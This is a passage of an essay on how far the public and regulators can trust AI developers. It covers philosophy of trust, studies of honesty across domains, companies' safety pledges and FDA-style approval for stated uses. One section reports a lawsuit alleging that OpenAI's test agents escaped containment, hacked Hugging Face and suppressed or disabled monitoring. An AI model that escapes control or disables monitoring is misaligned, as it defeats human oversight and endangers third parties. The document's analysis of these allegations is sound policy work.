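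Much of what they suggested comes down to specific facts that an auditor could check, such as whether the chief risk officer really reports to the board. A regulator that addresses the company as a whole could ask about things the company never made claims about, including the three unpublished tests. Addressing the company therefore deals with the problem of selective claims better than general trust does.

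Some rules already cover the company's conduct. ARI (2026) counted three American states with laws on developers' safety frameworks. The Washington think tank CSIS compared state and international frameworks in *Toward a Federal Framework* and found that nearly all required security measures, such as protecting models against theft, and that most protected whistleblowers. But ARI complained that no law or proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. A regulator may therefore learn a great deal about a company but lack the authority to say its practices are inadequate.

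### Reputation

Faulkner's account of general trust also shows why such trust is a poor guide to companies. If X doesn't have to rely on Y for anything in particular, then no particular failure shows that X was wrong to trust Y. Suppose the filter blocks only 95% of dangerous requests. Someone who believes in the developer can say that it made an honest mistake. If the developer then withdraws its promise to stop, the believer can say that it has learned more about the danger. Either explanation may be true, but a believer who always finds one will never change her mind. A determined critic can likewise dismiss every kept promise as publicity.

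Some philosophers regard this resistance to evidence as part of trust. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the view that trusting a friend can mean discounting evidence of his guilt. Discounting such evidence may be admirable in a friend, but a regulator who did so would be negligent.

A company can also work on its reputation directly. RSA's *What's trust got to do with it* (2023) argued that organisations are wrong to try to influence trust and reputation, and should start with how they make decisions and are organised, to become "more verifiably trustworthy." Outsiders mostly see what a developer shows them, such as its essays on safety and its chief executive's interviews. These cost little compared with a year's lost revenue, and a company that expects to break its promise has as much reason to produce them as one that expects to keep it.

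People can make general judgements more carefully. Someone who thinks the developer is responsible can say in advance what would change her mind, such as discovering that it had hidden a bad test result or weakened the committee that can order a halt. She can also give more weight to conduct that is hard to fake, such as giving up a profitable product or handing power to people the company can't dismiss. Her judgement would cover the whole company, and evidence could still prove it wrong. It would help her estimate what the engineer's managers would decide at two in the morning, though they might never have faced such a decision.

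## The case for rules and proof in place of trust

A government may prefer to set managers' duties by law and have an inspector check whether they met them, rather than guess what those managers would decide. Some people would deal with AI developers this way in general. They object that trust, whether domain-specific or general, leaves the public dependent on a company's good conduct when it could depend on duties and evidence. They draw on a philosophical argument about machines and a political argument about institutions, but the philosophical argument supports the political one less than it seems to.

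### Relying on machines

*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) objects to ethics guidelines from an expert group set up by the European Commission, which wanted the technology itself to be trustworthy, as well as the people and organisations behind it. Ryan thinks people can be confident in an AI system, believe it competent and be vulnerable to it, but that it can't betray them because it doesn't care about anyone and can't answer for what it does.

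In an example from Tavani, a self-driving car with a robot chauffeur refuses to run a red light although the owner's wife urgently needs a hospital. The owner feels let down, but Tavani admitted that calling this a betrayal would be unfair, since the robot's programming left it no alternative. *Limits of Trust in Medical AI* likewise concludes that the AI systems doctors use can be reliable but not trustworthy.

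Ryan's practical worry was that calling a model trustworthy gives it a status it hasn't earned and lets its makers disown their part in what it does. He thought it absurd for a carmaker to disclaim a crash because its software had made the decision. Carmakers that could blame the software would probably develop cars faster and make them less safe. If responsibility made companies more cautious, he welcomed that. Some writers argue instead that designers can't fairly answer for a machine that learns, because they no longer control what it does. Ryan's argument is also philosophical, and doesn't show whether people who call a machine trustworthy blame its maker less.

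Ryan's argument also doesn't show that trusting developers is a mistake, because he explicitly allowed for trust in the organisations behind AI. In his example, eBay's users rely on its website and algorithms but may trust the company. Someone who accepts his whole argument could still trust the invented developer completely.

Chen (2021), in *Trust and Trust-Engineering in Artificial Intelligence Research*, defended trust in machines against sceptics who say that AI systems lack intentions, or that technology is neutral and only its human users can be trusted. He suggested that a system borrows intentions from the people who design and use it, and that people are more likely to feel betrayed by a system as they become more dependent on it. But if a system's intentions come from its designers and users, trust in the system still depends on those people, and Ryan wanted to direct attention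 to them.

In *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023) responded to Thomas Metzinger, a member of the Commission's expert group who had called the group's guiding idea "conceptual nonsense". They proposed keeping "trustworthy AI" as a separate notion from trust between people, and applying it to the ethical choices in designing and using a system.

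Viehoff (2023), in *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, pointed out that if nobody can trust a machine, as Ryan holds, nobody can distrust one either, and a patient who says she distrusts a diagnostic program is misusing the word. He described an account by Nickel that avoids this problem. On Nickel's account, a doctor trusts the program if she gives it discretion over something valuable and expects it to serve its purpose, but she blames the designers if it fails. This answers Ryan's worry about blame and still lets her say she trusts the program. Viehoff thought that if everyone understood the concept in the same way, it wouldn't matter which version they adopted. That seems right for a hospital buying access to a model, because the hospital needs to know who will answer for a failure, whatever it calls its attitude to the model.

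### Whether checking is a way of trusting

In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, Nguyen described a kind of trust that people can have in a rope or the ground as well as in one another. Trusting something in this sense means having an attitude of not questioning that it will do its job. An experienced climber gives her rope no thought, while a novice relies on the same rope just as much but keeps worrying. Nguyen lost this kind of trust in other drivers after one hit him head-on. He still relied on them and thought no worse of their intentions, but he couldn't put them out of his mind.

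This makes checking look like the opposite of trusting. According to Zanotti and colleagues, Andrea Ferrario and his co-authors similarly think that a doctor merely relies on a medical system while she monitors it, and trusts it once she stops.

Nguyen's account allows for questions before trust begins. The climber may study ropes for a month, and she begins to trust hers when she stops questioning it. She can still ask general questions about ropes while trusting her own. A scientist who studies how memory fails still trusts her own memory if she doesn't question what she remembers about breakfast.

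Suppose a hospital manager tests the developer's filter in January, likes the results, and doesn't think about it again until the contract comes up for renewal. She trusts the filter in Nguyen's sense, and the test gave her a reason to. If she tested it every morning before letting anyone use the model, she would be relying on it without trusting it. Daily tests take up staff time, but if she goes a year without testing, she may not find out that the developer changed the filter in February. Nguyen had this worry about Google Search, which might change without its users knowing. He thought the danger couldn't be separated from the benefit, since this kind of trust creates efficiency "by removing checks".

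If trust means relying on someone who has a commitment, monitoring doesn't rule it out. Viehoff cites cases, described by Gordon, in which people seem to trust someone while monitoring them. A shopkeeper who counts the till every night may think her cashier is honest and feel let down if he steals. But if she believes that only the count keeps him from stealing, she is relying on the count. The two cases differ in what she expects would happen if she stopped counting. A regulator can ask what the developer would do without inspections, but doesn't need the answer before sending an inspector, because the inspection is useful either way.

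Checking may still damage trust. Baier thought proper trust should survive both parties becoming aware of it, but she also warned that trust may not survive an inspection of its roots. A friend who asked for proof of loyalty every week might lose the friendship. A government loses much less if inspections end its easy confidence in a developer, though it should care if inspections make the developer's staff less willing to volunteer bad news.

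### Institutions for companies that may be untrustworthy

Ryan borrowed Potter's example of a sexist employer who treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. Ryan used it to distinguish reliance from trust, but it also shows that a law can get women decent treatment from a man who wouldn't otherwise give it.

Applied to AI developers, the political argument is that governments should design institutions that work even if the companies turn out to be untrustworthy. This doesn't require anyone to think badly of a particular company, just as requiring two signatures on every large cheque doesn't imply that either signer is a thief.

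Such institutions would turn the invented developer's three statements into obligations. The company would pay a penalty for publishing a false account of its virus tests. If the company's carelessness let a request through the filter and that request led to a chemical attack, the victims could sue. The promise to stop would become a legal duty, and an official could order the halt if the directors didn't.

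Whether a penalty deters a company depends on the size of the penalty and the chance of getting caught. Suppose a developer could gain $200 million by releasing a model without testing it for self-copying, and inspectors would detect one such breach in four. A company that cared only about money would skip the test unless the fine exceeded $800 million, because a quarter of any smaller fine is less than the gain. If inspectors detected nine breaches in ten, a fine of $225 million would be enough. With better evidence about what companies do, a government can therefore deter breaches with smaller penalties.

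Penalties and lawsuits work badly for the worst dangers. A released virus could do far more damage than a company could pay for, and the payment would come after people had died. For such dangers, the power to stop a project in advance matters most, but an official can misuse that power or make a mistake, and halting a safe model would harm the hospitals that use it.

A stronger version of this view makes distrust the default. Chen was sympathetic to it where AI systems maintain or worsen injustice. He cited software that judges and parole officers used to predict reoffending, which showed bias against some marginalised groups. He thought distrust has democratic value in unjust regimes because it can temper tyranny. This supports protecting people who had no say in whether anyone used a system on them, but it doesn't justify disbelieving everything a developer says. If officials dismissed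 everything the developer's staff reported, the staff would have little reason to report anything.

### Acceptable risk and trustworthiness

Lawmakers may also present rules as a way of producing trust. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, argued that the EU had done this by treating a system as trustworthy if its risks were acceptable. According to their paper, the Commission said in 2020 that a lack of trust was one of the main things holding back the use of AI in Europe. Its 2021 proposal for the AI Act prohibited uses with "unacceptable" risks and required high-risk systems to pass an assessment before going on the market. According to The Regulatory Review's *Is the Artificial Intelligence Act Trustworthy?* (2023), the reasoning behind the proposal was that controlling the risks would increase trust, which would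 increase consumption and eventually innovation.

Calling a risk acceptable means judging that some amount of possible harm is worth bearing. Suppose a benefits office uses software that wrongly refuses one claim in 1,000. An official and a claimant may both find that acceptable, yet the claimant may distrust the office because it never answers appeals. Another claimant may trust a friendly office whose software gets one claim in ten wrong. Neither claimant could tell from approval of the software's risks whether to trust the people using it.

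Laux and colleagues reviewed research on trust in institutions and on AI in the public sector, and concluded that the EU had a simplistic idea of trust and was overstating what its law could do. In an earlier working paper, Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2022) had warned that citizens' trust might not match the trustworthiness of the systems in use. *Beyond trustworthy AI* similarly criticizes the Act as adopted for promoting trustworthy AI without setting an explicit goal for people's trust in one another or in institutions.

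*How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* takes a more favourable view of certification. In this view, certification gives users some assurance, so that they are doing more than merely relying on the system, and human regulators oversee the process. This is a reasonable defence of certificates, but if a provider certifies its own product, users still have to take the company's word unless a regulator checks the provider's claims.

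Someone who wants rules in place of trust can accept most of Laux and colleagues' criticism, because a law that prevented harm would be worth having even if it made nobody more trusting. But officials would still have to decide which risks were acceptable, and people who disagreed would need to trust those officials or be able to challenge them.

### Who checks the inspectors

Ryan quotes O'Neill's remark that trust becomes "redundant when action or outcomes are guaranteed". Fines and inspections guarantee nothing by themselves. Inspectors may be incompetent or take bribes, and an official with the power to halt a project may be afraid to use it. Appointing a second inspector to watch the first only raises the same doubts about the second. Baier noted that even people who cooperate under threat must trust the overseer with the whip to do his part.

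Nguyen made the more general point that relying on one person usually means relying on a chain of others. A patient who relies on her doctor also relies on the researchers the doctor has read, the statisticians whose methods they used, and the engineers who built their instruments. She usually has no idea how far the chain extends. Cryptographic methods and special hardware might shorten it for some claims about AI, but we would still rely on the people who design and install them.

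This answer works against anyone who hopes to do without trust altogether, but it is weaker against someone who wants to move trust away from the party with most to gain by abusing it. The developer would make money by breaking its promise to stop, while an inspector on a fixed salary wouldn't make money by letting it do so, unless the company hired her afterwards. The public also only needs to trust the inspector to do one job competently and honestly, which is the kind of trust O'Neill recommended.

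Several checks can be much better than one. If two inspectors each missed one hidden test result in five, independently of each other, both would miss only one in 25. But if they relied on the same misleading documents from the company, the second inspector might catch nothing that the first had missed.

Rules also depend on people's judgement and concern, because they can't anticipate every case. Nguyen discusses Karen Jones's imagined world of perfectly rational people, transparent to one another, who follow every other moral norm but never act because someone is counting on them. Jones thought it would be safe to live there, but that people couldn't enlist one another's help in their plans. An engineer who notices unexplained data transfers may face a case that no legislator foresaw. The law can require her to report anything suspicious and protect her job if she does, but she still has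 to recognise what is suspicious and care enough to look into it.

The case for rules is strongest where officials can describe a breach in advance and are likely to detect it. A government that can test the filter itself has no good reason to rely on the developer's figure of 99%. Rules also improve on the promise to stop, because a halt would no longer depend on the directors' willingness to lose money. But officials can order a halt only if they know that the model can copy itself, and they may have to rely on the company's own engineers to tell them.

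## Whether trustworthiness carries over from one area to another

A government that relies on a developer's engineers to report a dangerous model will want to know how likely they are to tell the truth. It probably hasn't seen them in that position before, so it has to look at how the company has behaved elsewhere. People who would trust developers task by task consider that record weak evidence, while people who would judge the developer as a whole consider it strong evidence. They disagree about whether people and firms that behave badly in one area also behave badly in others, and about how well outsiders infer conduct in one area from conduct in another.

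### Honesty in children and adults

The best-known evidence against a general trait of honesty comes from schoolchildren. In the 1920s, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American children chances to cheat, lie or steal when it seemed no one would find out. *Studies in Deceit* (1928) describes tests in which a child could copy from an answer key, add to her own score, or peek during a puzzle she was supposed to do with her eyes shut. Children who cheated in one way were only somewhat more likely than others to cheat in another. The average correlation between kinds of deception was about 0.23, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

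The children were more consistent when two situations were nearly the same. Hartshorne and May concluded that honesty is mostly a set of separate habits, each tied to a kind of situation. The situationists, whose view of character D'Cruz examined, still cite Hartshorne and May's results.

Rushton, Brainerd and Pressley (1983) replied in *Behavioral Development and Construct Validity* that a single test is a poor measure of character, just as one exam question is a poor measure of how well someone knows history. They noted that any two of the same project's tests of helpfulness correlated at only about 0.20, but a battery of five correlated at 0.61 with the children's reputation for helpfulness among their teachers and classmates.

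The same arithmetic applies to honesty. If every pair of tests correlates at 0.23, a child's average over ten tests should correlate at about 0.75 with her average over another ten, because the effects of particular situations tend to average out. But it should correlate at only about 0.42 with her result on one further test. A long record is therefore a much better guide to how someone usually behaves than to what they will do on a particular occasion. This matters for the invented developer's promise to stop if a model can copy itself, because the company may have to keep that promise only once.

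*Personal infidelity and professional conduct in 4 settings* (Griffin, Kruger and Maturana, 2019) used customer records that hackers had published in 2015 from Ashley Madison, a website for people seeking affairs. The researchers searched the records for more than 11,000 police officers, financial advisers, senior executives, and people whom the US Securities and Exchange Commission had accused of white-collar offences. Officers and advisers who used the site were significantly more likely to have committed professional misconduct. Companies whose chief executive or chief financial officer used it were more than twice as likely to engage in corporate misconduct. Differences between regions, firms and executives did not explain the relation.

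Using the website is a rough measure of infidelity, since people can have affairs without it or open an account and never meet anyone. The study also can't show that one kind of misconduct causes the other. And a doubled risk may still be low. If 5 in 100 companies commit misconduct, doubling the rate gives 10 in 100, so if a hospital refused to buy from any company with such executives, 90 of every 100 suppliers it rejected would have clean records.

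Infidelity and fraud, unlike a badly designed virus test, both usually involve deceiving someone. The study therefore fits Jones's view that competence varies more from one area to another than honesty does. It gives no reason to think that a company with weak biologists also has weak chemists.

### Firms that break more than one kind of rule

For companies, researchers can compare violations that different agencies punish. *Financial misconduct and employee mistreatment* (Raghunandan, 2021) examines both wage theft, such as unpaid overtime, and misconduct in financial reporting. Wage theft was more common at companies that had just met or narrowly beaten their earnings targets. After the authorities caught a company stealing wages, it became more likely to shift to financial misconduct.

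That last finding complicates any attempt to deal with each failure separately. Suppose a regulator fines the invented developer over its filter, and the company funds the repair by cutting its virus tests. The regulator would record an improvement in the filter, though the company had only moved the problem to its virus testing.

*Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) found a similar pattern in workplace safety. Firms that met or just beat analysts' forecasts had higher injury and illness rates than firms that missed them or beat them comfortably. The first group had also increased workloads and cut spending. These firms were short of money and time in a particular quarter, and that pressure affected several duties at once, even if nobody there had a general disregard for rules.

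Davidson, Dey and Smith (2015) give more support for the role of company culture in *Executives' "Off-the-Job" Behavior, Corporate Culture, and Financial Reporting Risk*. They compared executives' prior legal infractions and ownership of luxury goods with their companies' accounts. Executives with a legal record were more likely to commit fraud. Executives who owned luxury goods were not, but when one of them was chief executive, other insiders were more likely to commit fraud, and the company was more likely to make serious reporting errors by accident. The researchers thought these chief executives ran looser controls. If so, lax leadership can make a company both less honest and less competent, even when the leader breaks no rules.

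In all these studies, researchers could count only the violations that somebody detected. A company that attracts inspectors for one reason will probably have more recorded violations of every kind, so some of the apparent carry-over may come from closer inspection. None of the studies is about AI developers, but they make it hard to believe that trustworthiness in one area is completely independent of trustworthiness in another, at least where the same executives or the same shortage of money affects both. Outsiders can learn something about a developer's trustworthiness from earnings pressure or a change of leadership, even if none of its claims has failed yet.

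### How much one failure is worth

As an invented example, if a fifth of firms are careless in every area and fail any duty half the time, while the rest fail 5% of the time, an outsider who knows nothing else about a firm should expect it to fail a given duty 14% of the time (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.14).

Suppose a firm fails to maintain its filter. Among 100 firms, an average of 10 careless firms and 4 careful ones would fail this duty, so the probability that this firm is careless rises from 20% to 10 in 14, or about 71%. Its expected failure rate in an unrelated duty, such as reporting a bad result from a virus test, rises from 14% to about 37% (0.71 × 0.5 + 0.29 × 0.05). If carelessness about filters were independent of carelessness in other areas, that rate would stay at 14%.

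A success changes the estimate much less. If the filter had worked, the expected failure rate elsewhere would have fallen only from 14% to about 10%, because half of the careless firms would also have passed. Five successes in a row would bring it down to about 5.5%. On these numbers, even people who judge a firm fairly can lose general trust in it faster than they gained it.

Failures in any two duties correlate at about 0.27 in this example, close to the 0.23 that Hartshorne and May took as evidence against a general trait of honesty. Even so, this correlation is enough to more than double the expected failure rate. It may therefore matter a great deal to a regulator deciding where to send inspectors, even if it looks weak to a psychologist describing a child's character.

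Still, a firm with a 37% chance of failing the second duty will probably meet it. An outsider who concluded from one failure that the company could not be relied on for anything would usually be wrong about the next duty, though she would have good reason to check it sooner. The result also depends heavily on the assumption that some firms are careless throughout. If carelessness stayed within teams, the filter's failure would be a reason to check the chemists' other work, but not the biologists'.

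### Promises that developers have already made

Developers already have a track record on public safety promises. In 2023, leading AI companies began signing eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including commitments to test models before release and protect them from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 signatories on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 53%.

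The scores differed greatly between commitments. The average score for protecting model weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to copy to steal a model, was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies got zero. A customer who looked only at a company's overall score could easily miss this weakness. But since most of the companies share it, it is weak evidence about any one of them.

The study measured public disclosure, so a company that guarded its weights well but didn't say how would get the same zero as one that left them exposed. Wang and colleagues wanted companies to disclose how they meet their commitments in ways that others can verify. Until they do, the scores mostly measure how willing companies are to describe their own conduct.

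Later pledges have a similar problem. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish policies for handling severe risks from their most advanced models, and four more joined later. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, counted 12 companies with such policies. Anyone can check whether a company has published a policy, but checking whether its staff follow it is much harder. Newer promises, such as those made in September 2026 to give outside evaluators employee-level access, have hardly any record to judge.

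Companies can also change their promises. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, Anthropic pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate for the models it was building. It removed that pledge in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company argued that the world could become less safe if one developer stopped while less careful ones went ahead.

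That argument may be right, but it also applied in 2023, when Anthropic already had competitors. Anyone who relied on the pledge then was trusting the company to keep it even when that became difficult, and the company withdrew it before outsiders could find out whether it would. A study that scored Anthropic only on its current commitments would not count the withdrawal against it.

Anthropic announced the new policy openly, so the change gives little reason to suspect it of inventing test results. It gives more reason to doubt promises that would make a developer fall behind its competitors if kept, including promises by other developers under the same pressure. Another company's retreat from a similar promise would therefore make the invented developer's own promise to stop somewhat less credible.

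Companies can also close the internal teams that might hold them to their commitments. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) notes that Meta disbanded its Responsible AI team, Microsoft eliminated its Ethics & Society division, and OpenAI repeatedly reorganised its safety work under commercial pressure. The paper cites these cases in arguing for independent certification. A company can close a team and give its work to others, but outsiders often can't tell whether it has.

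### California's case against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, four months after the company's experimental agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during testing. The suit is an unusually direct attempt to use incidents as evidence of a company's character. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "the predictable result of an internal culture" that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety and accountability. These are allegations, and according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, no court has ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law.

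The state alleges that OpenAI deliberately left out or removed safeguards while training and experimenting with its models, although it assured the public that it tested them under strict control. In the weeks before the attack, OpenAI allegedly ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped the test environment, and it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it. The state also accuses OpenAI of failing to follow its internal policies. It says the company admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and answered subpoenas with little more than blog posts, other public information and redacted messages.

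OpenAI rejects much of this. In Myrow's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (2026), its spokesman Drew Pusateri said that the company had briefed the attorney general's office several times, had not stonewalled, and had not identified another incident as severe. He also said that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. In the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since July, and to its stronger safeguards.

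The figure of 80 incidents is hard to interpret. Bonta called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents" in a statement quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. IBTimes UK pointed out that OpenAI had reported these cases itself and that they were not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. Eighty losses of control would be alarming in 1,000 test runs but much less so in ten million. A developer that records every minor escape will also have a longer list than one that hardly looks.

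In the worked example, Pusateri's point about other labs would mean that careful firms also find it very difficult to contain their agents. If careful firms failed at this 30% of the time and careless firms failed half the time, one such failure would raise the expected failure rate in an unrelated duty from 14% to only about 18%, because a failure that is common even among careful firms is weak evidence of carelessness. But if every lab has the same problem, it could also be that more than a fifth of them are careless. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reported that Bonta said in September that his office was examining Anthropic as well.

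The state's allegations about OpenAI's conduct would therefore be much better evidence about its culture than the escape, if a court found that it ignored warning signs, broke its own policies and misled the public. A careful firm facing a hard technical problem would seldom do those things, and a company that ignored warnings about its agents might well ignore a warning about its biology tests. But the state alleges only that OpenAI either missed the signs or ignored them, and the difference matters a great deal here.

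OpenAI's record of disclosure is also mixed. According to the Associated Press, Bonta cited OpenAI's own October report that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A company that wanted to hide all its failures would not have published that. Papakonstantinou and colleagues warned that a firm that documents its systems' weaknesses gives regulators and plaintiffs a roadmap, while a competitor that says little avoids that risk. But a company can publish selected incidents and still withhold the full list from an investigator, as the state accuses OpenAI of doing.

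Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that discovery in the lawsuit, when each side must hand over evidence, could produce a fuller account of what happened. Internal messages might show who knew about the escaped agents and when. If the case settles before trial, outsiders might have only the allegation and the denial.

### Failures of skill and failures of honesty

People respond differently to different kinds of failure. Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004) tested this in an experiment reported in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*. Participants watched a recorded job interview in which it emerged that an accountant had been accused of filing an incorrect tax return for a client. In one version she was accused of not knowing the tax rules well enough, and in another of deliberately understating the client's income. She either apologised or denied responsibility, and participants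 rated how much they would trust her.

An apology restored more trust than a denial when the accusation concerned competence, but a denial worked better when it concerned integrity. People also trusted the accused woman more if she had apologised and later evidence proved her guilty, or if she had denied the accusation and later evidence proved her innocent.

The researchers' explanation was that people weigh evidence about skill and evidence about honesty differently. Even a skilled accountant makes mistakes, so one error doesn't rule out skill, and a promise to do better is believable. But people assume that only dishonest people cheat, and that dishonest people may behave honestly when it suits them. They therefore take an apology for cheating as confirmation of dishonesty, and later good behaviour does little to change their minds.

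This asymmetry is reasonable if honest firms very rarely cheat. Suppose that in the worked example the careful firms hid a bad test result only 1% of the time, while the careless ones still did so half the time. One hidden result would raise the probability that a firm was careless from 20% to about 93%, and its expected failure rate in an unrelated duty to about 47%. The failed filter raised that failure rate only to 37%. So the participants' harsher reaction to dishonesty need not have been a prejudice. However, they knew the stranger only from a few minutes of a recording, and people may react differently to a company.

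The finding gives companies a reason to present dishonesty as incompetence. If the invented developer had knowingly published a false figure for its filter, it would do well to deny that anyone knew and apologise for a measurement error. OpenAI has responded to its troubles in the way that Kim and colleagues' results would favour. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the company called the July attack a "warning shot" and promised tighter controls on its agents and more isolated test environments. It denied the accusation of stonewalling. This response may be accurate, but a dishonest company with good advisers would have reason to give the same one, so it is not much evidence either way.

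### Trust in AI by field of use

People also seem to divide their trust in AI by subject. Nikolova and Angrisani (2025), in *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*, ran a survey experiment with 1,491 American adults in March and April 2024. Each participant read three short passages about advances in language, medicine and dating. A randomly chosen group read about advances involving AI, and the others read about different scientific developments in the same fields.

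On average, people trusted the AI advances less. The gap in trust was smallest in medicine, even though mistakes there can be fatal, and largest in personal relationships. The factors associated with the gap also differed by field. Fear explained most of it for language and excitement explained most of it for medicine, while the most important factor for dating was whether people thought the development would benefit society.

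But each field had only one AI passage. The medical one described software that detects cervical cancer in images, and the dating one covered chatbots such as Replika, which some people treat as romantic partners. People might have trusted medical AI less after reading about a program that denied insurance claims. The experiment is good evidence that trust in AI varies with the use, and weaker evidence that medicine as a whole has an advantage. Its questions were also about technologies, not the companies behind them, so it can't show whether someone who trusts a firm's cancer software would trust the firm's promises.

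Online discussion suggests that people often judge AI products by using them. *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues, 2025) analysed 230,576 posts about generative AI from 39 Reddit communities, written between November 2022 and June 2025. Paid annotators labelled a sample, and language models classified the rest. Trust modestly outweighed distrust. Writers mostly discussed whether the systems worked well and reliably, and the most common reason they gave for trusting or distrusting them was personal experience. One student was delighted with a physics cheat sheet that ChatGPT had made, while another user complained that GPT-4 had stopped following simple instructions.

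Reddit users are not a representative sample of the public, and the labels were uncertain, since only three of the five labellers had agreed on 39% of the posts that the researchers kept from the labelled sample. Still, personal experience is a sensible basis for deciding whether to use a chatbot for physics notes, but a poor one for judging whether the company would report a dangerous model, because ordinary users never see the company do that.

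### What a single poll question hides

Results are gloomier in polls that ask about AI companies in general. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey cited by Papakonstantinou and colleagues, 59% of the American public and 55% of the AI experts surveyed had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Pew published these figures before California's lawsuit and before Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause, so they can't show how people reacted to either.

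This doesn't contradict the Reddit study. A person can like a chatbot without trusting the company that makes it. The question also covers both developing and using AI, so a respondent may have been thinking of OpenAI, their bank, or an employer that uses software to screen job applications. "Responsibly" could refer to skill, honesty or concern for the public.

Suppose one respondent believes the invented developer's claim about its filter but thinks its promise to stop is worthless. Another trusts the directors to stop but doubts that their chemists can build a filter. Both might tell a pollster that they have little confidence in the company, though they disagree about almost everything it has claimed. If a government responded to the poll by requiring better filters, it would not address the first respondent's distrust. Experts and the public may likewise have reached their similar figures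 for quite different reasons.

In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, a review of psychological research, Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) distinguish trust in a system's performance from moral trust, which concerns whether people see the system as ethical and sincere. In their example, autonomous weapons might be more efficient than soldiers, but people strongly distrust them, largely because they see them as less moral. Pollsters who asked only whether the weapons worked would miss this objection. If they asked only about trust, they would not learn whether people doubted the weapons' accuracy or their morality.

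People's behaviour may also differ from what they tell pollsters. Everett and colleagues describe a cross-cultural study, not yet peer-reviewed, in which people reported trusting moral advice from AI less than advice from humans, but changed their own judgements by similar amounts after hearing either. In other studies, some people said they trusted a system and then didn't use it. People who tell pollsters they have little confidence in AI may therefore still rely on it heavily, and a company's sales figures are poor evidence that its customers trust it.

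Many professional investors doubt that they can judge companies' responsible-AI practices in detail. Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of 56 people working in venture capital, 73% of whom thought that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially. Only 27% felt their firms had expertise on the subject, and 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. The survey was small, but investors who can't assess a company's particular claims have an obvious reason to rely on its general reputation. Their mistakes would then depend more on which companies they had heard good things about than on how far trustworthiness carries over from one area to another.

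## How regulators have divided trust between products and firms

Regulators usually have to put in writing what they are allowing a company to do, whereas investors can rely on its reputation. In medicine and laboratory testing, regulators mostly approve a product for a stated use or a firm for a stated task. Two US agencies have also trusted firms more broadly. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tried to shorten its review of products from software companies it trusted, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let Boeing employees make official judgements about the company's aircraft.

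### Approval for a stated use or test

In the United States, whether software counts as a medical device depends on its intended use. FDA's *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022) quotes the legal definition, which covers products intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, or to affect how the body works. The law puts devices in three classes. Class I devices must meet general rules, class II devices must also meet special ones, and class III devices need the FDA's approval before sale.

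Suppose a company has FDA clearance for software that checks adults' brain scans for bleeding, and now wants to sell it for use in children. The company has to decide whether this is a major change in the intended use. If it is, the company must send the FDA a new application, with evidence about children, and wait for an answer before marketing that use. If it doesn't wait, the FDA can treat the software as unlawfully marketed, even if the code is the same and works well. The agency often begins with a warning letter, and can then seize products, ask a court to stop the sales, or seek prosecution. Leaving children off the label may not protect the company, because the FDA can infer the intended use from advertisements and what salespeople tell hospitals.

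The FDA does not regulate the practice of medicine, so doctors may use a lawfully sold device outside its approved use, for example by trying software approved only for adults on a child. This is called off-label use. The limits of the approval therefore bind the seller, and a professional who knows the patient takes responsibility for going beyond them.

Testing laboratories have a similar system. Under the international standard ISO/IEC 17025, an accreditation body sends assessors to check whether a laboratory is competent to carry out particular tests, then publishes a list of the tests it approved, called the scope of accreditation. A laboratory might be accredited to measure lead in drinking water but not in soil.

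If a customer sends the laboratory soil, it can usually still do the test, but it must not present the result as accredited. A customer or official who needs an accredited result can then refuse the report. If the laboratory claims the result is accredited, the accreditation body can demand a correction, and can suspend, narrow or withdraw the accreditation. To add soil to its scope, a laboratory must show that its method works, usually by comparing its results with other laboratories' on shared samples, and then satisfy the assessors.

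A laboratory that tests soil poorly may keep its accreditation for testing water, unless the assessors trace the problem to something both tests depend on, such as record-keeping or honesty. This is domain-specific trust in a firm rather than a product, so a regulator can assess a firm without trusting it in general.

### The FDA's attempt to certify companies

The FDA began its precertification pilot in July 2017 because software makers revise their products much faster than the 1976 device law was designed to handle. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, described the idea in *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report* as approving products according to how much regulators trust the manufacturer. A company that had shown a strong culture of quality would get a shorter review of each new product, and the FDA would monitor the products' performance after sale.

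Only nine companies took part because the Paperwork Reduction Act requires a federal agency to get approval from the Office of Management and Budget before it collects the same information from ten or more parties.

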